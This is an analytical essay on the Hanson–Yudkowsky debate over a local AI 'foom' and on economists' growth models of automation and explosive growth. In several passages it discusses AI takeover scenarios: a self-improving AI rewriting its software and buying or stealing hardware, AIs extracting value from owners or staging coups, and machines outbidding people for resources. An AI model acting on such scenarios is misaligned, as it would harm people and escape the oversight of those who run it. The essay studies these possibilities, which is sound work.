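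Much of the case for working on AI safety early depends on whether one system can overtake everyone else. If it can, its goals have to be right before it starts to pull ahead. If no system gets far ahead, law and competition can restrain one that misbehaves. Hanson accepted this reasoning in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017).

### Hanson's cases

Hanson opened on 12 November with a thought experiment. Tools help people make other tools, and sometimes a group of tools improves one another in a loop. These bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and by his count no more than three in history raised world growth by much for long. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a promising set of tools and asks for investment. It plans to run them through such a loop in private until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. With a prize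 that large, even a tiny chance of success would justify investing, so Hanson asked what could convince an investor that UberTool had that chance.

The next day Hanson offered a real candidate for UberTool. In 1962 the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 his laboratory showed a thousand computer professionals a working mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. The team understood computers, the most powerful invention of the century, years before almost anyone else. It worked on the same kind of loop that UberTool had planned, but it took over nothing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. His tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools.

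Hanson doubted that Engelbart lacked only a few key ideas. He thought that traveling through time to see modern software wouldn't have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which build up across a large community of makers and users.

On 16 November Hanson listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. A lead widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when each win makes the next one easier. It narrows when rivals can copy one another, share standards, or need one another's parts. Early life seems to have wiped out all its rivals on Earth. The gaps between winners and losers were much smaller in farming and industry, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

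Leaks can stop a fast-growing project from overtaking everyone else. Suppose a project starts with a millionth of the world's productive power. To draw level with everyone else combined in a month, it needs about twenty more doublings than they get, or one every 36 hours. If everyone else can copy each gain a week later, the project's relative lead stops growing after a week, when its share has grown about 25-fold, to 25 millionths of the world's productive power.

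Yudkowsky doubted that AIs would leak in this way. In passages quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 scorecard of the debate, he argued that the AI designs of the day were too different to exchange anything they had learned. He thought even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts and have trouble reading each other's thoughts. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start with many incompatible designs and then converge on one.

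### Yudkowsky's cases

To Yudkowsky, comparing Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI was "flabbergasting". Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains.

Yudkowsky used a wheelbarrow to explain how recursive self-improvement differs from ordinary progress. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed, the distance it has travelled grows linearly. If its speed is instead proportional to the distance it has already travelled, the distance grows exponentially. Evolution has improved brains and brains have improved science, but people have not yet used science to redesign the brain. An AI that rewrites its own code would be improving the system that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky expected its abilities to grow either very little, if each improvement led to too little further improvement, or explosively.

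His first precedent was the origin of life. For billions of years, a star that burned longer than others had no effect on the design of the next star. Then a molecule formed that could copy itself. Some copies contained errors, and the few that copied themselves better as a result spread. The first replicators were tiny, but every living thing descends from them. Nobody could have predicted this from earlier trends.

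Yudkowsky's second precedent was the hominid brain. He read the fossil record as showing that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If so, large gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder to find. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". He also thought that insights come in cascades, in which one discovery makes several others possible. Hanson answered that insights probably follow something like a power law, with a few that apply widely and many that apply narrowly.

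Yudkowsky therefore distrusted the economists' extrapolations, which treat human minds as a constant. The pace of Moore's law, for example, depends partly on how fast human engineers think. He argued that if minds running a million times faster did the engineering, progress should speed up regardless of the old trend, though he declined to say by how much. He had the same complaint about Hanson's growth modes. He pointed out that house prices had risen for a long time and then fallen without any great change in the underlying causes.

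### What the cases can establish

Hanson replied that whether two things are alike depends on what one wants to know. A hammer's length and head weight matter for how hard it hits, while its texture and colour matter for how it would look on a wall. For a system that grows by adding to its knowledge, he preferred the concepts of growth economics, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades, to those Yudkowsky had worked out for himself. Yudkowsky answered that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the word "singularity" was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". Hanson conceded a 25–50% chance that the series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before.

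Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a head start and a feedback loop among tools aren't enough for a takeover. It is little evidence about a loop that improves the minds doing the work, because nobody has ever had one. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* raises a similar objection to Hanson's growth modes, because science advances by explaining mechanisms, not by assuming that the future will be like the past. The objection is fair, but an explanation that has never predicted anything isn't worth much either, and Hanson was right to ask for one that had made predictions.

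Yudkowsky's precedents have a different weakness. Chimpanzees couldn't copy the human brain, and nonliving things couldn't copy the first replicator, so on Hanson's list these are cases with almost no leaks. They show that a new kind of optimiser can outpace every older kind, but not that one member of the new kind will outpace the others, which a local takeoff also requires. Humans, for example, overtook the other apes as a species, not because one person got smarter than everyone else.

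Hanson and Yudkowsky also talked past each other here. Hanson was asking how fast a project could grow compared with other projects, while Yudkowsky's strongest arguments were about how fast AI could grow compared with people. Both could be right. If machines improved a thousand times faster than people do, but in thousands of competing firms, Hanson would be right about competition between projects, and people who couldn't keep up would still have reason to worry. The two men used the word "unfriendly" differently as well. Hanson first used it for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the rest, and Yudkowsky had to explain that he meant an AI with bad goals.

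Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on Hanson's list of factors. Yudkowsky accepted all of them and added several, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and didn't see why AIs would have more of this kind of advantage than a human team with good tools. Most of their disagreement depends on this factor, and historical cases can't settle the dispute because no human competitor has had much recursivity.

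### Jane Street and "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics"

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. Yudkowsky's scenario was a "brain in a box in a basement" that improves until it can outthink humanity. He guessed that about ten insights, and perhaps only one or two big ones, separated the AI of the day from a superhuman one. Hanson thought that people are powerful mainly because of what their societies have accumulated. He said that if someone gave a group of people better brains and left them in a forest, everyone else would still outcompete them. Yudkowsky replied that other animals had millions of years longer to accumulate things but lost to humans because they lacked the right kind of brain.

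Hanson wrote afterwards that AI succeeds "when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously". One of his examples was Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, which combined many small contributions.

Two years later, Yudkowsky (2013) restated his case in economic terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Yudkowsky recalls that when the two men met at a conference in Oxford before the 2008 debate, Hanson surprised him by proposing to use production functions and to check his theory against past growth curves. He had never thought of doing so. The 2013 report borrows many ideas from economics, such as returns on investment, microfoundations and the Lucas critique (Robert Lucas's warning that patterns in economic data can break down when policy changes, because people change their behaviour). On this point, an economist influenced Silicon Valley's AI theorists.

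The report's main question is how much an AI gains when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky introduces it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction in a reactor grows when k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce, is above one. Fermi's k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, and without them k would have been below one. If the neutrons that emerged immediately had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi ran the reactor for 28 minutes, or fourteen doublings, which would have taken 1.4 seconds at the faster rate.

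For an AI, better software is like the prompt neutrons, because the AI can use it at once. New chip factories take years to pay off. Yudkowsky describes three cases:

| Returns on reinvestment | What happens |
|---|---|
| k well below one ("intelligence fizzle") | Self-improvement soon stops paying, and life goes on much as before |
| k just above one ("intelligence combustion") | AIs gradually do more of the world's thinking, and the whole economy speeds up, perhaps until it doubles every month to year |
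| k well above one, with fast reinvestment ("intelligence explosion") | The first AI past the threshold rewrites its software, buys or steals more hardware, and then designs its own molecular factories |

In the first case, gains rise only with the logarithm of effort. If an AI puts 1,000 units of thought into improving itself, it gains about 6.908 units. Reinvesting those raises the gain to only 6.915, and further reinvestment adds almost nothing. Yudkowsky tentatively attributes the second case to Hanson. The third is Yudkowsky's own view, and his main evidence for it is still the hominid brain.

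Yudkowsky's report does not estimate k. He proposed instead that each side write down its curve for returns on reinvestment and state which historical observations would contradict it. This was better than arguing over whether an AI is more like a mouse or a replicator. Economists later built formal models of this kind of feedback. But k mostly describes whether AI speeds up. Whether the takeoff is local also depends on who else can use each improvement, which was Hanson's point about leaks.

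Bryan Caplan, the colleague who attacked Hanson's ideas about ems, agreed with him on Econlib (2013) that a superintelligence, if one came, would arrive gradually and in many places. He was more surprised that Hanson took superintelligence seriously at all, since "Observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination."

### Hanson's later posts

When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Hanson complained that it assumed a local takeoff without arguing for one. He asked how one small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world, which was already trying as hard as it could. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and involves iron, and pictures a blacksmith forging an industry. He made an exception for brain emulation. An emulation that almost works is nearly useless, so the first working one could bring a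 sudden gain.

In the 2017 post, Hanson listed what a local takeoff requires. A small team has to find a big improvement in its AI's design, and that improvement has to lead quickly to others while rivals improve much less. The AI must then be better than the rest of the world combined at either innovation or theft. Hanson granted that the first team to build an atomic bomb might be a rough analogy, if it had also had the resources to use the bomb. Without a local takeoff, he expected AI to resemble firms and governments, which are already more powerful than any individual but are mostly kept in check by law, competition, social norms and politics. He concluded that people who think a local takeoff unlikely should place much less value on doing AI-risk work now.

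That conclusion is premature, because people could also lose control gradually, to many AIs in many firms. Hanson addressed this in *AI Risk Again* (2023), where he compared AIs to managers who take more than their due from the owners. He thought, without giving evidence for the figures, that people could tolerate AIs costing them two or four times as much in this way as managers do now, because the economy would be growing so fast. Some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but each would be a small part of the world.

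In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Hanson still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. In 2022, according to *Robin Hanson asks Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, he observed that machine-learning systems were similar in ability, were improving gradually, and showed no inclination to mount a coup. A year later he called chatbots "especially unlike" the self-improving agents with hidden intentions that people feared.

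### The record to 2026

Neither man predicted how AI would develop. The table follows the verdicts in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, lead anywhere? | No | It was promising | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Does AI need enormous computing power? | No, a 2008 desktop might be enough | Yes, along with a mass of content | Hanson |
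| Can AI systems share what they learn? | Hardly | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Much less than Hanson thought | Yes | Disputed |
| How many insights are missing? | About ten at most | A few large and very many small | Disputed |

The scorecard put Hanson slightly ahead overall, but its readers disagreed about several rows. One objected that developers mostly retrain AI systems from scratch, which is what Yudkowsky's view would suggest. Another noted that merging two models works only if they had the same starting point.

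Each side can point to an AI system that supports its view of how much AI depends on human knowledge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky said this looked "a heck of a lot more" like his hypothesis than Hanson's. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. Later large language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's view better, but they are also much more general than the collection of specialised modules he had imagined.

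Yudkowsky has claimed GPT-3, the 2020 language model, as a success for his side. He recalled telling Hanson that a simple design could work across many fields, since humans design cars without a special brain region for cars. The scorecard's compiler searched the book but couldn't find that argument. More importantly, Yudkowsky has conceded that capabilities turned out to scale a great deal without self-improvement. This made it seem more plausible to him that AI could stay at interesting levels short of superintelligence for a while before any foom.

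By 2026, AI development had gone against Yudkowsky's scenario of a small team in a basement building an AI that outpaces everyone else. The leading systems are large trained models that cost billions to develop, and several laboratories build them at nearly the same level. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. This short lag fits Hanson's argument that advances would leak between developers.

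But the record doesn't yet include an AI that does most of the work of improving itself, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicted that the major American laboratories would soon automate large parts of their own research, and that within a year or two each would have an effective workforce in the hundreds of thousands. If that is right, the self-improvement loop Yudkowsky described will start in several places at once.

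Neither man has spent much effort on the debate lately. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, finds that roughly the first two thirds of the book retell the story he told between 2005 and 2008. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, a later opponent of Hanson's thought Yudkowsky had "thrown in the towel" on debating Hanson again. In the autumn of 2026, Hanson wrote mostly about morality and cultural drift.

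A lag of four months is reassuring only at ordinary rates of growth. World output grows by about 1% in that time, but a project that doubled its abilities every month would be sixteen times ahead of a rival four months behind it, and one that doubled them every week would be more than 100,000 times ahead. For Hanson to be right about a takeoff that fast, copying would have to speed up along with research. It might, since AIs could do the copying too, but a rival can't copy what a laboratory keeps secret. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson called it "quite rare" for powerful technologies to stay secret within one project for long. But if abilities doubled every week, a secret would only have to last a few months to give the project a very large lead.

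## Growth models at the 2017 NBER conference on the economics of AI

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly on a blog. Nine years later, a much larger group of academic economists took up AI at a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference in Toronto on 13 and 14 September 2017. Three University of Toronto professors organised it. In *Introduction to "The Economics of Artificial Intelligence"*, which opens the resulting book, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) gave its purpose as setting the research agenda for economists who work on AI.

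### The meeting and its guests

NBER's programme, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists fourteen papers. Joseph Stiglitz, Jeffrey Sachs, Paul Milgrom and Erik Brynjolfsson were among the speakers, Daniel Kahneman was a discussant, and Larry Summers sat on a policy panel. Most papers covered ordinary economic questions, such as privacy, trade, market design and the productivity paradox. Judging by titles, abstracts and the published versions, only two dealt with singularities or superhuman machines, one by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and the other by Stiglitz and Anton Korinek.

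People from the technology industry took part mainly as speakers at lunch and dinner. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla spoke at lunch on the first day. The dinner panelists were three leading AI researchers who also worked for technology companies: Geoffrey Hinton (Google), Yann LeCun (Facebook) and Ruslan Salakhutdinov (Apple). Hal Varian of Google co-wrote one paper, and an Amazon economist discussed another. The funding came from other sources, which the conference book, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), lists as the Sloan Foundation, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups at the University of Toronto.

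### Tasks as weak links

Aghion and colleagues wanted to explain why two centuries of automation had not raised growth or capital's share of income, even though the simple version of Zeira's model predicts that it should. They kept Zeira's division of production into tasks but set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, so the least productive tasks limit output.

With an elasticity of one half, their equation for output becomes

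Y = A ÷ [m²/K + (1 − m)²/L]

where m is the share of tasks that machines do. Firms spread capital K evenly over those tasks and labour L evenly over the rest. However large K gets, output can't exceed A × L/(1 − m)², because the tasks that still need people hold it back. If machines do half the tasks, the ceiling is four times A × L.

The same assumptions determine how income divides between the owners of capital and workers:

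capital's share ÷ labour's share = [m/(1 − m)]² × (L/K)

Aghion and colleagues describe this as a race. The first factor rises as machines take over more tasks. The second falls as the economy accumulates capital, because the automated goods get cheaper and, by the Baumol effect, take up a shrinking share of spending, as food has. If m rises from 50% to 60%, the first factor grows 2.25-fold. Neither share changes if capital per worker also grows 2.25-fold in the meantime.

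### Nearly complete automation with steady growth

Suppose that machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year. The workforce is constant, A stays at one, people save 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. With an elasticity of one half, the equations give this path:

| Year | Tasks that machines do | Growth of output, % a year | Capital's share of income | Output per worker (year 0 = 1) |
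|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 0% | 1 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.8 | 14% | 6.4 |
| 200 | 86% | 1.9 | 26% | 41 |
| 300 | 95% | 2.0 | 31% | about 280 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 2.0 | 34% | about 14,000 |

By year 500, people do less than 1% of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, and growth is steady. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, growth also settles at 2%, with a capital share of about a third.

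Growth continues because automation raises the output that each worker makes possible. Each time the number of tasks left to people halves, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, and only half as many tasks limit output. Together, these changes quadruple the maximum output. If the number of remaining tasks falls by 1% a year, it halves in about 69 years, and output that quadruples in that time grows 2% a year.

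Capital's share settles because the opposing forces on it balance. In the long run it equals the sum of the growth and depreciation rates divided by the saving rate. With growth of 2%, depreciation of 5% and a saving rate of 20%, capital's share is 35%.

The calm result depends on slow automation, a condition Pascual Restrepo worked out for them. In this example growth is twice the rate of automation, so if machines took over 7.5% of the remaining tasks each year, growth would be 15%, and the formula puts capital's share at 100%. At that pace machines would take over about half of the tasks left at the start within ten years and nearly four fifths within twenty. If AI automates work faster, the model gives 15% growth and a labour share that falls towards zero, even though every task is a weak link.

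### How well the model fits the record

The steady path also requires automation to be the only technical progress. Aghion and colleagues admit that this is too extreme, since people went from ploughs to tractors and then to tractors with satellite navigation. If machines also improve, either growth or capital's share generally has to rise over time. In one simulation, they let A grow 2% a year and chose a path of automation that kept capital's share constant. Growth accelerated for as long as automation continued.

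They alternated thirty years of automation with thirty years of none to get something closer to American history. This can produce a high capital share with slow growth, which is roughly what the United States had in 2017. But they write that other parameter values give a wide range of outcomes, including a capital share that later rises. The model shows that steady growth is compatible with a lot of automation, but it can't predict the future path because they choose how fast automation proceeds.

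They also looked for evidence of the race in industry data. Capital's share had risen in many American industries outside services. Carmakers were an obvious place to look for an effect of automation because they bought more than 56% of all new industrial robots in 2014. But across industries, adding robots from 2004 to 2014 had little correlation with a rising capital share. Aghion and colleagues listed other forces that affect capital's share, such as weaker unions, higher markups and the growth of "superstar" firms, and concluded that nobody could yet say how much of the change was due to automation.

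### Machines that produce ideas

The same tasks can describe research. With weak links, and with capital growing faster than the number of researchers, the equation for new ideas becomes approximately

growth rate of A = C × S ÷ A^(1−φ)

where S is the number of human researchers and C measures how much automation multiplies their effort. With an elasticity of one half, C is 1/(1 − m)², where m is now the share of research tasks that machines do. The exponent 1 − φ (phi) says how much harder ideas get to find, so it is the β of the research equation given earlier.

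A single burst of automation raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate, as long as φ is below one. If machines take over half of people's research tasks, effective research quadruples. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.4 for the American economy. At that value, productivity ends up about 50% higher than it would otherwise be, and growth then returns to its old rate.

Continuous automation does raise long-run growth:

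growth rate of A = (growth of C + growth of S)/(1 − φ)

This matters if the number of researchers stops growing. Bloom and colleagues found that American research effort grew by an average of about 4.5% a year. With an elasticity of one half, automating 2.2% of the remaining research tasks each year would have the same effect on growth without any additional researchers.

### Two types of singularity

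Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound, but output is finite on every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite on a particular date, as in the hyperbola that Roodman later fitted to world history. Among futurists, Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 seemed to them like Type I and Vinge's prediction like Type II. They also cite Yudkowsky's 2013 report, which used concepts from economics, among the mathematical treatments of Type II.

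They give four routes to an explosion:

| What machines take over | Further condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All production of goods | Technology keeps improving | Type I |
| All research, while people still make the goods | φ above zero | Type II |
| Enough of the tasks in both, with an elasticity of exactly one | γ above one (see below) | Type II |
| All thinking, including AI's work on itself | Self-improvement has increasing returns, and AI can also speed up physical work | Type II |

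The first route is the explosion that Nordhaus derived, with output proportional to A × K. On the second route, ideas make people richer, people invest more, and the extra machines do more research. A simplified version, in which the growth rate of A is proportional to A^φ, shows how long this takes. Productivity becomes infinite after

1 ÷ (φ × current growth rate)

years. If φ is 0.5 and productivity is growing 2% a year, that is 100 years. If φ is 0.1, it is 500 years. If φ is zero or negative, it never happens.

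The evidence is against a positive φ for the economy as a whole. A β of 3.4 implies a φ of −2.4, in which case automating research alone would not cause an explosion.

The third route is more worrying for sceptics because it combines research with production. Here the condition is that

γ = [σ/(1 − α)] × [b/(1 − φ)]

is above one. In this formula α is the share of goods tasks that machines do, b is their share of research tasks, and σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. Suppose σ is one and machines do the same share of both kinds of task. Even with a φ of −2.4, γ passes one once machines do about 77% of the work. The reason is that nearly automated production turns extra output into more machines very efficiently, and those machines do more research.

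But the third route needs an elasticity of exactly one. If it is even slightly below one, machines have to take over every task before growth can explode. So whether the threshold is 77% or 100% depends on a number that Aghion and colleagues assumed and did not estimate. They argue for a value below one on the grounds that if capital could easily replace researchers, saving alone would have been enough for explosive growth, without any automation.

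Aghion and colleagues' proof for the third route contained a mistake, though the result is correct. On his copy of the published chapter, Charles Jones marks the proof's last step as wrong and thanks the economist Phil Trammell for a correct proof. A margin note also mentions an "elegant proof" by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

### Obstacles to an explosion

Aghion and colleagues take bottlenecks as seriously as growth explosions. Machines may never learn some essential task, which would rule out the explosions that require complete automation.

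Ideas may also run out. Growth economists explain falling research productivity in two ways, and AI affects them differently. Under the "burden of knowledge", which Benjamin Jones described in 2009, each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can contribute. An AI that can absorb a whole literature may escape that burden. Under "fishing out", people find the easy ideas first, leaving harder ones for later. AI doesn't help much with this, because it "wouldn't change what is in the pond". The same limit could apply to an AI's search for improvements to itself.

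Physical laws could hold growth back even after complete automation. Computers became more than a hundred billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, but power plants improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits how much better they can get. Aghion and colleagues imagine a superintelligence that makes some tasks infinitely productive but can't improve others, so output depends entirely on the tasks it can't improve.

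That limits growth, but output could still rise enormously. With an elasticity of one half, if half of all tasks became free and their workers and machines moved to the other half, output would quadruple. If nine tenths became free, it would rise a hundredfold. A hundredfold rise in ten years would be a takeoff even if growth then stopped.

The last obstacle is that fast machines could remove the incentive to do research. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues model each innovation as two steps, the first done by machines and the second by human researchers. An innovator earns profits only until the next innovation replaces the product. If machines complete their step almost instantly, human researchers have almost no time to profit, so they stop doing research and growth falls to zero. Aghion and colleagues point out that this result disappears if machines can also do the second step. They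 add that if the machines cost money, nobody would pay to speed up the first step once the second had stopped.

None of this was a forecast. Aghion later forecast much more ordinary growth in *AI and Growth* (2024), in which he and Bunel compared AI with earlier technological revolutions and estimated that it would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade.

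### New tasks for people

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo were not on the programme, but they wrote a chapter of the book, and much of the thinking about automation at the conference is based on their 2016 paper *The Race between Man and Machine*. They explain steady growth without relying on weak links. In their model, research can either automate an existing task or invent a new one that people do better than machines, at least at first.

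Suppose the economy uses the newest hundred tasks, and machines do forty of them. In a year, firms automate two more, and inventors create two new tasks for people. The two oldest tasks, which machines were doing, become obsolete. Machines still do forty of the hundred tasks, so capital's share stays constant even as automation continues.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also explain why the two kinds of research might keep pace with each other. Automation makes labour cheaper relative to machines, which makes it less profitable to automate the next task and more profitable to invent tasks that use people. The economy therefore tends to return to balance after a burst of automation. If capital is cheap enough, however, this tendency fails and machines can end up doing everything.

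This account is plausible for the past two centuries, when the descendants of farm workers became programmers and physiotherapists, but doubtful for AI as capable as a person. The model assumes that people have an advantage in new tasks. People have had this advantage so far because earlier machines could do only what they were designed for. A machine that learns new work as quickly as people do could take over a new task as soon as someone invents it.

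David Autor and Anna Salomons tested the fear of a "robocalypse" on data from 19 countries over more than 35 years. In the NBER abstract, they report that employment falls in industries where productivity rises, but that total employment grows because richer customers spend more in other industries. Like Nordhaus's tests, theirs cover a period in which machines left plenty of work for people.

### Korinek and Stiglitz on who gains

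At a meeting in Washington a few months later, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) presented *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, which describes two views of AI. In the first, AI is another wave of automation, which hurts some workers for a while and creates new jobs. In the second, human labour becomes redundant once machines have general intelligence. They called the second possibility "rather important".

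In their conference paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) argue that the main problem is income distribution. Economists often point out that technological progress can make everybody better off, but Korinek and Stiglitz think this is inadequate unless economists also explain how.

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if people could buy insurance before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators, everyone would want cover against ending up as a worker whose wage collapses. The winners from AI would then owe money to the losers, and this compensation would be part of an efficient market. Nobody can buy such a policy, because it would have to predate the idea of AI, nobody can write a contract about an invention that doesn't exist, and innovators know more about the risk than workers do. They conclude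 that a government that redistributes is supplying what a perfect market would have supplied. If redistribution costs too much, it is rational for the losers to oppose the technology.

In their model of full automation, machines are perfect substitutes for workers. In the short run, each extra machine worker adds its own output, but it also lowers wages and raises the return on traditional capital by an equal amount. In the long run, firms can build as much labour as they like, so something they can't build, such as land, limits growth, and its owners receive all the gains. A tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, so the government can tax these gains and pay workers without harming the economy.

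If the government can't make such transfers directly, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest shorter patents, which bring down consumer prices sooner, or a tax on capital. The capital tax works only if it doesn't discourage saving very much.

The paper's final part considers superhuman intelligence, either in people who enhance themselves or in separate machines. Korinek and Stiglitz fear a return to Malthusian conditions, in which the superior beings take a growing share of scarce resources until ordinary people fall below subsistence. For example, if machines already buy nearly all of a fixed supply of energy and their spending on it doubles every year, the price also nearly doubles each year. A person on a fixed income can then afford about half as much energy as the year before.

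In this scenario, people could die out without any machine breaking the law, because machines outbid them for scarce resources. Korinek and Stiglitz hope that policy can prevent this, but the tax on scarce resources works only while a government can collect it from the owners. They do not address the politics, which they call perhaps the more difficult question.

Tyler Cowen was their discussant, as he noted on his blog, Marginal Revolution (Cowen 2017). His chapter in the book, excerpted on the blog in *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is about what consumers pay. A seller can offer software cheaply to poor customers because another copy costs almost nothing, but each additional device costs at least as much as the last, which leaves less room for discounts. Cowen therefore expects AI to be less egalitarian if hardware is the constraint. He cautions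 against assuming that the constraint will be software, since the best phones also depend on new materials. If hardware is the constraint, it could be one of the scarce factors whose owners collect the gains in Korinek and Stiglitz's model.

### What the conference left out

None of the book's 24 chapters is about losing control of AI. They cover general-purpose technology, jobs and inequality, regulation, and the use of machine learning in economics. The closest title is "Punishing Robots", a chapter about who should pay when a robot causes an accident. In Aghion and colleagues' growth equations, a superintelligence raises productivity but has no goals of its own, and nobody has to choose between faster growth and safety. In Korinek and Stiglitz's chapter, machines can impoverish people but do not attack or deceive them.

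The economists made this omission despite having access to people who knew the technology. Hinton spoke at the conference dinner, and in 2023 he left Google and began warning publicly that AI might escape human control. In 2017 the economists treated AI as a cheaper kind of capital, and their tools for studying capital could not represent AI acting against its owner's wishes.

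## Models of growth when all labour can be automated

In the 2017 conference models, complete automation was the extreme case, reached after a long process. Other economists have started from complete automation. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), which first circulated in 2020, surveys their models and sorts them by what AI does. AI that produces goods lets capital "self-replicate", while AI that does research lets it "self-improve". Self-replication alone can produce very fast growth.

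### Machines that build machines

If machines can do every task, they no longer run short of workers as they do in Solow's model, and twice as many machines do twice as much of everything. Output doubles, even if the tasks are strong complements. It is then

Y = A × K

where K is capital and A is what one unit of capital produces in a year. If people save a share s of output and a share δ of capital wears out each year, then

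growth = s × A − δ

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) calculate growth under artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for AI that can perform every task people can. In their calibration, a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, and 10% of capital wears out each year. An economy with 100 units of capital therefore produces 50 units of output. If people save 56% of that, they add 28 units of capital, lose 10 to wear and end the year with 118. Output then grows 18% a year and doubles about every four years.

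The result depends heavily on saving:

| Share of output saved | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0 |
| 30% | 5 |
| 40% | 10 |
| 56% | 18 |

At a saving rate of 20%, roughly the American investment rate, this fully automated economy would not grow, because its investment would only replace the machines that wear out. Korinek and Suh expect people to save more because capital would earn 40% a year after depreciation. Households in their model require a return of 4% plus two percentage points for every point of growth, so they save enough for the economy to grow 18% a year. Real savers might respond less strongly, though the owners of the machines would receive nearly all the income and could afford to save most of it.

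If the machines also keep improving, so that A rises, growth accelerates without limit, as in Nordhaus's model.

Trammell and Korinek describe the change in terms of two growth rates, the rate at which capital could grow by itself and the rate at which technology makes workers more productive. The economy grows at the slower rate if machines and workers are complements, and at the faster rate if they are good substitutes. If the rates were 10% and 2%, a shift from complements to good substitutes would raise growth from 2% to 10%.

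The survey also covers models in which this fails. In Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray's model, robots replace workers perfectly in ordinary production but less well in making robots. If making robots still needs people, the number of people limits the number of robots, and growth stops at a higher level of output. Growth continues only if, in a well-equipped factory, one robot's work produces more than one robot's worth of work, just as k must be above one in Yudkowsky's reactor.

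Land, minerals or energy could also limit growth. Korinek and Suh ran a version of their model in which a fixed resource receives 10% of income, and without other technical progress the economy eventually stopped growing.

### The case for explosive growth

Davidson wrote his 2021 report because Open Philanthropy wanted to know how soon AI might transform the economy. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated about an 80% chance that, by 2100, there would be AI that makes world output grow 20–30% a year. Davidson asked whether growth economics gave a reason to dismiss such a forecast, and concluded that it did not. He defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year.

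Besides the broken feedback loop between output and population, he gave two other arguments. The first is that many ordinary growth models, built to explain steady growth, predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively. The second, which requires no model, is that 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another increase, because world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

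In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, every economist thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, and their mean estimate was 2.1%. Davidson gave this limited weight because the participants rated their own expertise at about six out of ten, saw growth figures for the twentieth century only, and were not asked about outcomes less likely than 10%. He still called explosive growth "plausible but far from certain". He also thought stagnation was plausible, because slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers.

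In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the objections to explosive growth, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation. They judged most of them unlikely to be decisive, but left regulation and physical bottlenecks as open questions. According to Trammell and Korinek, Erdil and Besiroglu think that if someone develops AGI this century, there is about a 50% chance that growth rises at least tenfold.

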